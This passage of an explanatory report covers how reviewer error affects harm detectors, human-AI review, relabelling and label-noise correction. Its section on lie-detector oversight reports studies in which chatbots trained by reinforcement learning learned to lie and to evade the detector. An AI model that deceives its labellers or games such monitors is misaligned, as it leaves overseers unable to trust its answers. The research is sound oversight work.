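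The limits also depend on who reviews the cases. Older systems used rejection learning, which passed on cases where the model was uncertain, regardless of who would review them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, in which the system also accounts for how the reviewer is likely to decide. It might keep a difficult case if the available reviewer would probably do worse.

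Testing this idea takes many human decisions on the same cases, which are expensive to collect. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) at Feedzai, a fraud-prevention company, instead simulated 50 fraud analysts judging bank account applications. The analysts' chances of error vary with the details of the application and, for most of them, with the fraud model's score.

The simplest system declined the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, sent the next highest to randomly chosen analysts and accepted the rest. Its errors added up to about 755, compared with 918 for the model alone, counting each missed fraud as 1 and each false alarm as about 0.05. Raising the share of applications that analysts could review from 20% to 50% hardly changed the result.

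Attempts to match each case to the best analyst did worse than random assignment with a mixed team, at roughly 765 to 790. The researchers suspect that their data held too few frauds to estimate how often each analyst missed one. When the target is rare, there are few positive examples, which makes it hard both to estimate a reviewer's r and to train a detector.

The same group did better with a later method, described in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024). They trained one model to predict the errors of nine simulated analysts, then assigned cases to minimise the total expected cost without overloading any analyst. The analysts saw only applications that a first model had flagged, with its threshold set at F = 5%. In the main scenario, with λ = 0.057, their decisions imply an r of about 0.83 and an f of about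 0.28.

| How the system handled flagged applications | Cost per 100 |
|---|---|
| Decline all of them | 4.79 |
| Let a second classifier decide | 4.58 |
| Assign them at random to the analysts and the classifier | 4.0 |
| Assign them by predicted error | 3.4 |

An f of 0.28 is acceptable here because a missed fraud costs about 18 times as much as a false alarm, though it would be terrible in a random sample. By the odds formula, an application is worth reviewing if its probability of fraud is between 2% and 20%. About 11% of the applications the analysts saw were fraudulent, so the average one was worth reviewing.

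The researchers designed the simulated analysts so that each would, on average, cost less than automatic rejection, because otherwise including them would do harm. The comparison with declining everything therefore doesn't show whether a bank's own analysts would meet that standard. The gain from using predicted analyst errors to assign cases also depended on the costs. When false alarms were only a fifth as expensive, this method did no better than random assignment.

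### Reviewers fooled by the same cases

The formulas rT and fF require the reviewer's error rates on flagged conversations, which may be higher than on ordinary ones. If the reviewer copies the detector's verdict in 30% of cases, as in the earlier example (r = 0.93 and f = 0.335 on flagged conversations), the detector and reviewer together catch 37% of the harm instead of 60% at a final false positive rate of 0.1%. If the company doesn't know about the copying and runs the detector at F = 2%, the final false positive rate will be 0.67%, nearly seven times the target.

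FiFAR offers a rough estimate of how much shared mistakes reduce the benefit of review. Two of its analyst groups have similar overall error rates, but one relies heavily on the model's score and the other relies on it less. Randomly assigned review by the more independent group reduced the cost from 918 to about 740. With the group that tended to agree with the model, the cost fell only to about 815, so shared mistakes removed about two-fifths of the saving. A company would miss this difference if it tested its reviewers only on a general sample. It needs to measure r and f on flagged cases, showing reviewers the same information they see in daily work, and measure them again after moving the threshold.

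Experiments with people are less encouraging than the formula. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped where people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives the effects as +0.46 and −0.54.

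*Confirmation bias* (2025) also reports that the losses came in tasks where people made decisions, while tasks where they created content showed gains. It reports that the experiments from 2022–23 showed no overall effect in either direction.

The earlier review left open whether its findings would hold for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers, nearly all absent from that review. People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments had tested the AI by itself. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the human checks on their work were small.

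The careful reviewer in the normal-score example fits this pattern because they are better than the detector. At a false positive rate of 5%, the reviewer catches 90% of harmful conversations and the detector catches 80%. The weaker reviewer is an exception, catching 60% at a false positive rate of 20%, where the detector catches 95%. Yet adding this reviewer's check works as well as a stricter threshold, and better if the system acts automatically on the highest scores. A reviewer who is much worse than the detector can still help if their mistakes are independent of the detector's.

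Reviewers who see an AI's advice often stop judging cases independently. In an experiment described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, recruiters with a higher-quality AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. A person who is competent when working alone may therefore not improve a strong detector.

Still, the better of the person and the AI working alone is a demanding standard for a screening system. If the person is better, meeting that standard without the AI would mean having people read all million conversations. In the 2026 analysis, combinations also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Checking flags without seeing the scores is closer to that division of work than taking an AI's advice on every case. But Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory because the experiments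 differed in many other ways.

### Trusted labels for suspected lies

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has studied a check on flagged cases that supplies training labels. Developers often train a chatbot on comparisons in which a labeller picks the better of two answers. A labeller who falls for a lie teaches the chatbot to lie. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a method called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), which works as follows:

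1. Trusted, costly labellers mark a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive.
2. Engineers use these labels to train a lie detector, a simple classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations.
3. The detector scores the remaining answers. Trusted labellers judge those it flags, and cheap labellers judge the others.
4. The engineers train a reward model to predict the labellers' preferences, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

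The tests used about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and a formula simulated the labellers. The cheap labeller prefers an unflagged lie to the truth 73% of the time, and the trusted labeller prefers a flagged lie 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave state 5%, but the rewards they set imply 12%.) A truthful answer is not penalised if the detector flags it by mistake. The trusted labeller therefore acts as a reviewer who misses lies at random at a fixed rate and never mistakes a truth for a lie.

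If the detector catches 70% of lies, these rules make about 30% of the labels favour the lie. Yet when the detector caught less than 70%, chatbots trained by reinforcement learning lied in answer to the great majority of questions, over 85% in some cases. The wrong labels were concentrated on lies the detector missed, so the reward model could learn to favour those lies and the chatbot could learn to produce them. With realistic detectors, chatbots trained by a different method, which learns from fixed pairs of answers and explores less, lied in answer to less than 25% of questions.

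*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) repeated the test on larger models. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from a model with 1 billion parameters, but only 14% from one with 405 billion.

SOLiD-Defer, a version that penalises every flagged answer without asking a trusted labeller, did about as well as the version that asks one. Its rate of undetected lies was 10–20% when the detector caught at least 90% of lies. The trusted labeller had few mistakes to correct, because a detector trained on the same kind of data wrongly flagged only 0.3% of honest answers from Llama models and 1.9% from Qwen models.

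Those false positive rates rose sharply when the detector's training data came from a different source. Hollinsworth and colleagues report rates of 4% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen, with the detector still catching 90% of lies. The trusted labellers would then have to read at least 430,000 of every million honest answers from Qwen, instead of 19,000.

SOLiD-Defer produced no more undetected lies even in a test where the detector flagged about half of one model's honest answers. But that result covers only lies, and Hollinsworth and colleagues did not study how the training affected the models' broader capabilities. Penalizing half of all honest answers could make a chatbot less useful without making it less truthful, and preventing that may be the main reason to pay for the human check.

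## Whether second opinions and statistical correction recover the lost gain

The damage from reviewer error would matter much less if the error were cheap to repair. A company can pay people to read some conversations again, or it can estimate how often its reviewers err and adjust training to account for it. Second readings repair random mistakes well, and at 1% prevalence one way of using them costs very little. Statistical correction mainly fixes thresholds. Neither method does much about mistakes that reviewers share.

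### Voting and confirming

Suppose three careful reviewers (r = 0.9, f = 0.05) read each conversation independently and the majority decides the label. The majority catches a harmful conversation if all three reviewers or exactly two of them do, which has a probability of 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. The probability that the majority flags a harmless conversation, calculated the same way, is 0.007. The third reviewer needs to read only the conversations on which the first two disagree, about one in ten, so the vote takes about 2.1 readings per conversation instead of three.

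Having a second person confirm only the positive labels takes less work. It lowers r to 0.9² = 0.81 and f to 0.05² = 0.0025. At 1% prevalence, it adds about 6% to the work and raises label purity from 15% to 77%.

The last two columns of the table give the number of readings equivalent to one perfect label. This number is the cost formula's result multiplied by the number of readings per conversation.

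| Method | r | f | Purity at 1% prevalence | Readings per perfect label, η = 1% | Readings per perfect label, η = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 0.90 | 0.05 | 15% | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| Majority of three | 0.972 | 0.007 | 58% | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Second reader confirms positives | 0.81 | 0.0025 | 77% | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Confirmation, which gives extra readings only to positive labels, works best when harm is rare, because most of the damaging errors are then among those labels. When 30% of the conversations in a queue are harmful, reading each conversation once gives the most benefit per reading. The two methods do equally well at a prevalence of about 16%.

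Confirmation also raises the share of harm missed from 10% to 19%, while the vote cuts it to 3%. If the same labels determine what happens to a conversation, the vote may be worth the extra reviews it requires.

### Mistakes that readers share

These figures assume that the readers err independently. If two readers' false alarms have correlation ρ, both flag a harmless conversation with probability f² + ρf(1 − f). If their catches are equally correlated, confirmation raises purity to 53% when ρ is 0.1 and 34% when ρ is 0.3, instead of 77%. A second reader who copies the first one's label 30% of the time produces a correlation of 0.3, which is a good reason to hide the first label. Even at that correlation, confirmation takes 3.9 readings per perfect label, about half as many as a single reader needs.

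The damage is worse when the shared mistakes fall on particular kinds of conversation. If each reader flags 60% of a harmless kind of crime fiction but only 40% of veiled threats, all of them harmful, a detector trained on one reader's labels ranks the fiction higher. A majority vote of three readers flags 65% of the fiction and 35% of the threats. If a second reader must confirm each flag, the figures are 36% and 16%. Both methods keep the wrong order, because the conversations each reader is more likely to flag are also more likely to get a final positive label. Adding voters makes the problem worse, and a majority of eleven would flag 25% of the threats. Second opinions therefore remove random errors, which a detector could average out with enough labels, but leave the shared errors, which extra labels can't fix.

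*AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated code review at Meta, provides good evidence that reviewers miss the same failures. Two teams of engineers separately judged 56 code changes written by an AI agent, 36 of which had failed hidden tests. One team judged 3 of those 36 changes incorrect and the other judged 4 incorrect, so requiring both teams to agree would have confirmed at most 3 failures. The engineers spent about five minutes on each change and could see only its title, summary and code. They needed to see the tests, and a third team with the same information would probably have missed the failures too.

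### Reading again or reading something new

A reading spent on an old case is one that a new case doesn't get. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, studied this choice for labellers who are right with probability p on every case. The accuracy of a vote among 2N + 1 of them is

Σ C(2N + 1, i) × p^(2N + 1 − i) × (1 − p)^i, summed over i = 0 to N,

where i is the number of wrong votes and C counts the ways of choosing who casts them. Three voters raise an accuracy of 70% to 78%. If p is below 50%, extra voters lower it.

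Sheng and colleagues simulated such labellers on 12 data sets, including one in which a classifier learned to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. When labels were 60% accurate and 100 mushrooms were already labelled, collecting more labels for those 100 improved the classifier more than labelling new mushrooms. When labels were 80% accurate and only 50 mushrooms were labelled, labelling new ones helped more, because a classifier trained on 50 mushrooms has limited accuracy even if every label is correct. Relabelling becomes more worthwhile when new cases are expensive to prepare. With 60% accuracy and a case costing three times as much as a label, giving every case five labels beat giving it one on 11 of the 12 data sets and tied on the other.

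Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, got less favourable results for relabelling. With workers who were right 55% of the time and a fixed number of labels, relabelling improved the classifier on only 5 of 12 data sets. They traced the difference to three things:

- **The classifier.** A model that can only learn a single age cut-off for "senior citizen" will place it roughly correctly despite wrong labels. A model that can treat every age separately will memorise the errors, so it gains more from clean labels.
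- **The workers.** Three votes turn an accuracy of 75% into 84%, but they turn 55% into only 57%, and accurate workers leave little to correct.
- **The budget.** In a simulation with 75% accuracy, relabelling was better at first, but single labels overtook it at around 60,000 labels.

The last result agrees with the ranking proof.

Choosing which cases to relabel is difficult. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016) found in *Re-Active Learning* that standard active learning methods do poorly when they can relabel old cases as well as label new ones. One reason, which Sheng and colleagues had pointed out, is that a classifier can stay unsure about a case whose labels already settle it, so the method wastes further labels on it. Relabelling only the cases whose labels conflict also fails, because it never returns to cases whose labels agree but are wrong. With 60% accuracy and evenly balanced classes,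 when three labels agree, they are wrong 23% of the time.

Sheng and colleagues got the best results when they chose which examples received extra labels by combining the classifier's uncertainty with a statistical measure of uncertainty about the existing labels. With labelers who were 60% accurate, this gave an average classifier accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 78.8% for using the classifier's uncertainty alone and 73.7% for spreading the extra labels evenly.

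Later experiments suggest that relabelling helps mainly when errors are frequent. *ActiveLab* (2023) describes it as vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* reserved a fifth of its labelling budget for asking the same simulated annotator again. With 30% of labels wrong, a classifier of handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy when the system rechecked labels it found suspicious and 88% when it picked labels at random. With 10% wrong, how it chose them made very little difference.

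Those noise levels are a poor guide for rare harms, because at 1% prevalence an f of only 5% makes second readings worthwhile. The experiments also made the annotator's errors independent from one reading to the next. People sometimes change their minds, as Grossman did on blind rereading, but a barrister who has a private definition of relevance will probably apply it again.

### Rechecking the labels that the detector disputes

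In *FAST2*, Yu and Menzies (2017) tested targeted rechecking on a search for rare positives. Their tool helps researchers find the relevant papers among thousands of search results. They used four completed literature reviews in software engineering, in which 0.8% to 2.6% of the papers were relevant. After every 50 new labels, the tool prompts the reviewer to recheck the labels that differ most from its classifier's predictions, mainly those marking papers irrelevant.

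The simulated reviewer had 70% recall and 70% precision, as Cormack and Grossman had estimated for human reviewers. At these prevalences, r is 0.7 and f is between about 0.2% and 0.8%. The table gives the range of median results across the four reviews.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Papers read, including rereadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66–70% | 86–95% | 660–1,640 |
| Majority of three | 73–77% | 100% | 1,208–3,193 |
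| Cormack and Grossman's recheck at the end | 65–87% | 85–99% | 660–1,910 |
| Targeted rechecking during the search | 81–90% | 85–98% | 897–2,531 |

An error-free reviewer without any rechecking found 91% to 98% of the relevant papers and read 500 to 1,180 papers. Targeted rechecking recovered most of the lost recall but required about twice as much reading as the error-free reviewer. It required 12% to 54% more reading than leaving the errors uncorrected on three of the four reviews. On the fourth, it required 39% less, because uncorrected errors had made the search run far longer than necessary.

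The vote did worse because three readers who each recognise 70% of relevant papers recognise only 78% by majority. If the tool brings back every relevant paper that a reviewer misses, the reviewer recognises 91% (1 − 0.3²) over the two readings. This method rechecks negatives instead of positives, which suits reviewers who miss a lot and seldom raise false alarms. For the careful reviewer at 1% prevalence, rereading negatives without guidance would add false alarms, so the method depends on a classifier good enough to pick out the likely misses.

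A classifier can find suspect labels even when it has very few labels to learn from. Kapugama (2025), in *Isolating Noisy Labelled Test Cases in Human-in-the-Loop Oracle Learning*, looked for wrong labels among the 20 or so answers that people give when teaching a program to recognise a software bug. For most of 552 faulty programs, the method found more than two-thirds of the planted errors with few extra questions, but the simulation assumed that people always answer correctly the second time. These recheck methods also don't help when the classifier has learned to make the same mistake as the reviewer. As with the recheck of the jailbreak evaluator, using the corrected labels to score the same classifier would overstate its performance.

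### Deciding whom to believe

A vote counts everybody equally. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to weight each person by their estimated accuracy without knowing any correct answers. It is a procedure for fitting a latent class model, and works like this:

1. Give each conversation a provisional probability of being harmful, such as the share of its readers who labelled it harmful.
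2. Treat these probabilities as if they were true, and estimate the prevalence and each reader's r and f from them. A conversation with a probability of 0.67 counts as 0.67 of a harmful one and 0.33 of a harmless one.
3. Use the estimates to recalculate each conversation's probability. Start from the odds implied by the prevalence. Multiply them by r/f for each reader who said "harmful" and by (1 − r)/(1 − f) for each who said "harmless".
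4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 shows that a majority vote can label an item harmful when it probably isn't. At 1% prevalence, the starting odds that an item is harmful are 1 to 99. A careful reviewer's positive label multiplies those odds by 18, and a negative label multiplies them by about 0.105. If all three reviewers say "harmful", the probability is 98%. If two do and one doesn't, it is 26%, but a majority vote records both items as harmful. A team that knows its reviewers' error rates can train on these probabilities or send the two-to-one cases to another reviewer. The method also gives more weight to a strict reviewer's positive label, which multiplies the odds by 180 when r is 0.9 and f is 0.005.

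The estimates of r are imprecise when harm is rare. A reader who has labelled 1,000 random conversations has seen about ten harmful ones, so even if we knew exactly which ones they were, the estimate of a true r of 0.9 would have a standard error of almost 0.1. Shared mistakes are more dangerous. If two readers use the same wrong definition of harm and a third uses the right one, the method can rate the third as unreliable and give that person's labels less weight. An unweighted majority vote would also get those cases wrong, but it wouldn't reduce the weight of the third reader's labels on every other case.

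### Correcting the training loss

Engineers who know r and f can also correct for them during training. A detector learns by minimising a loss, which is a penalty for scores that disagree with the labels. Let L₊ be the penalty a score would earn if the conversation were harmful, and L₋ the penalty if it were harmless. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues showed in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013) how to combine the two so that random errors cancel out on average:

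- for a positive label, use [(1 − f)L₊ − (1 − r)L₋] / (r − f);
- for a negative label, use [rL₋ − fL₊] / (r − f).

For the careful reviewer, each positive label counts as 1.118 harmful conversations and −0.118 harmless ones, and each negative label counts as −0.059 harmful conversations and 1.059 harmless ones. In a random sample of 10,000 conversations, the 585 positive labels add 654 harmful conversations and the 9,415 negative labels subtract 554, which leaves the true number, 100.

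This cancellation is delicate. If the engineers believe that f is 4% when it is really 5%, the corrected total is 215 harmful conversations instead of 100. If they believe it is 6%, the total is −18. With enough data, a detector trained using estimates r̂ and f̂ learns the value

(f + (r − f)η − f̂) / (r̂ − f̂),

which still rises with η as long as r̂ is greater than f̂. The wrong estimates therefore distort probabilities and thresholds and leave the ranking intact, apart from conversations whose value falls below zero. With f̂ at 6%, those are the ones with η under 1.2%, so the top of the ranking is safe.

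For the same reason, even a correct adjustment does little for T at a fixed F, and it doesn't recover the information lost to reviewer errors. Correction can improve the ranking when reviewers have different error rates and read different material. If a reviewer with f = 0.05 reads most of the German conversations and one with f = 0.005 reads most of the English ones, an uncorrected detector will tend to score German conversations higher. Subtracting each reviewer's f removes that bias, although an error in either estimate of f reintroduces some of it.

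The negative weights cause a further problem for flexible models. A detector that memorises a positive label can make L₊ almost zero while L₋ keeps growing. Because L₋ has a negative weight, the total loss then falls without limit. Training therefore pushes the detector to become more and more confident in individual labels, including wrong ones. Engineers can avoid this by leaving the loss unchanged and converting the detector's probability s into f + (r − f)s before comparing it with the reviewer's label.

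### One skilled analyst or five

If reviewers differ a lot in skill, a company may do better to rely on the best one than to combine several. By Sheng and colleagues' formulas, three reviewers who are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time reach 90.2% by majority vote, hardly better than the best of them alone. With accuracies of 65%, 80% and 95%, the vote reaches only 91%, so the company would do better with the best reviewer alone. For the detector in the running example, one reviewer with r = 0.9 and f = 0.01 takes 2.4 readings per perfect label at η = 1%, fewer than a vote of three careful reviewers requires.

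Chung, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies*, tested this with ten analysts at a financial company. The analysts looked for employees emailing confidential data out of the company. They could see subject lines and file names but, for privacy reasons, not the messages or attachments. Each analyst labelled 20 emails a day for eight days, and the detector had picked 14 of each day's 20 as likely violations. Three analysts each trained their own detector, two swapped detectors halfway through, and five trained one together. A separate team with access to the full emails supplied the correct answers for the final test.

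The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

| Who trained the detector | With labels adjusted for confidence | With plain yes-or-no labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best single analyst | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Other two single analysts | 0.74, 0.73 | 0.65, 0.64 |
| Group of five | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Analysts who swapped | 0.69, 0.65 | 0.64, 0.61 |

Chung and colleagues conclude that labels from a single highly skilled analyst work best, even compared with labels from a group of five who all read the same emails and so did five times as much work.

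But the evidence is thin, because it rests on one unusually good analyst, whose lead over the next best shrinks from 0.07 to 0.01 when plain labels replace the adjusted ones. The adjusted labels also turned some low-confidence misses into positives, and the researchers suspect that the higher scores came partly from more evenly balanced classes in the evaluation. The group rule was also poor, since it counted an email as a violation if any two of the five analysts said so. With independent analysts at f = 0.05, that rule produces about 20 times as many false alarms as requiring a majority. The study is therefore stronger evidence for screening analysts than against voting.

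Screening analysts requires a test with known answers, because confidence is a poor indicator of skill. In the first experiment, the individually trained detectors tended to improve more after rounds in which their analysts felt confident. In a second experiment by the same team, however, the analysts who trained the better detectors gave more correct labels but reported less confidence. Across all analysts, confidence and correctness correlated at −0.55.

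### Letting a model check the labels

A language model could do the second reading for much less money than a person. Shahidi and colleagues tried this on labels that Meta's software process automatically produces to record whether engineers accepted or abandoned a code change. Their model reads each change together with its label. It keeps the label if it can explain it from the code, and otherwise it usually abstains and the case is dropped. The researchers randomly flipped a quarter of the labels in two data sets to see how many errors the model would remove.

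| | Code-optimisation changes | Changes with hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels before and after | 24.9%, 20.4% | 25.2%, 14.0% |
| Wrong "fail" labels dropped | 13 of 24 | 19 of 21 |
| Correct "fail" labels dropped | 16 of 73 | 20 of 27 |
| Wrong "pass" labels kept | 19 of 22 | 10 of 11 |

Noise fell more on the second data set, but that result is less impressive because the model dropped nearly everything labelled "fail", right or wrong. Shahidi and colleagues note that a rule discarding every such label would have done as well. In a search for rare harm, such a rule would throw away most of the positives. On the first data set, the model did distinguish correct labels from wrong ones, keeping 78% of the correct "fail" labels and 46% of the wrong ones. But a careful human reader confirming positives would keep 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones.

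The model also left nearly all the failures mislabelled "pass" uncorrected. The researchers wrote its instructions to favour keeping good changes, and they say teams can adjust this. A model used this way can check positive labels, but it won't recover many missed cases.

In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one model labels every case, a second estimates the chance that each label is wrong, and people review the labels most likely to be wrong by that estimate. On a collection of small photographs, a classifier was 81.6% accurate when trained only on the machine's labels and 88.7% accurate when trained only on human labels. It reached 88.0% when people reviewed 11.5% of the machine's labels. On five of six data sets, the best version of the method came within two points of training on human labels alone, with people reviewing between 10% and 34% of the cases.

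The system also adjusts the training loss, but one version that is sound in theory did badly in practice. It picks cases for review at random, favoring suspicious ones, and divides each human correction by the case's chance of being picked. On average, this gives the same loss as having humans label every case. But a correction to a case with a 1% chance of selection counts 100 times as much, and a few such cases can dominate training. On photographs of cars, accuracy fell to 11.5%, compared with 87.9% for human labels. Reviewing the most suspicious cases and giving them normal weight reached 85.9%.

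These experiments treat human labels as correct and measure accuracy on tasks where the classes are much more balanced than in a search for rare harm. Lin, Shi and colleagues set the amount of human review equal to the model's error rate. At 1% prevalence, a model that labelled everything harmless would have a 1% error rate, so people would review only 1% of the conversations. That would correct the labels only if the second model placed nearly all the harmful conversations in that 1%, and a model able to do that would already be an excellent detector.
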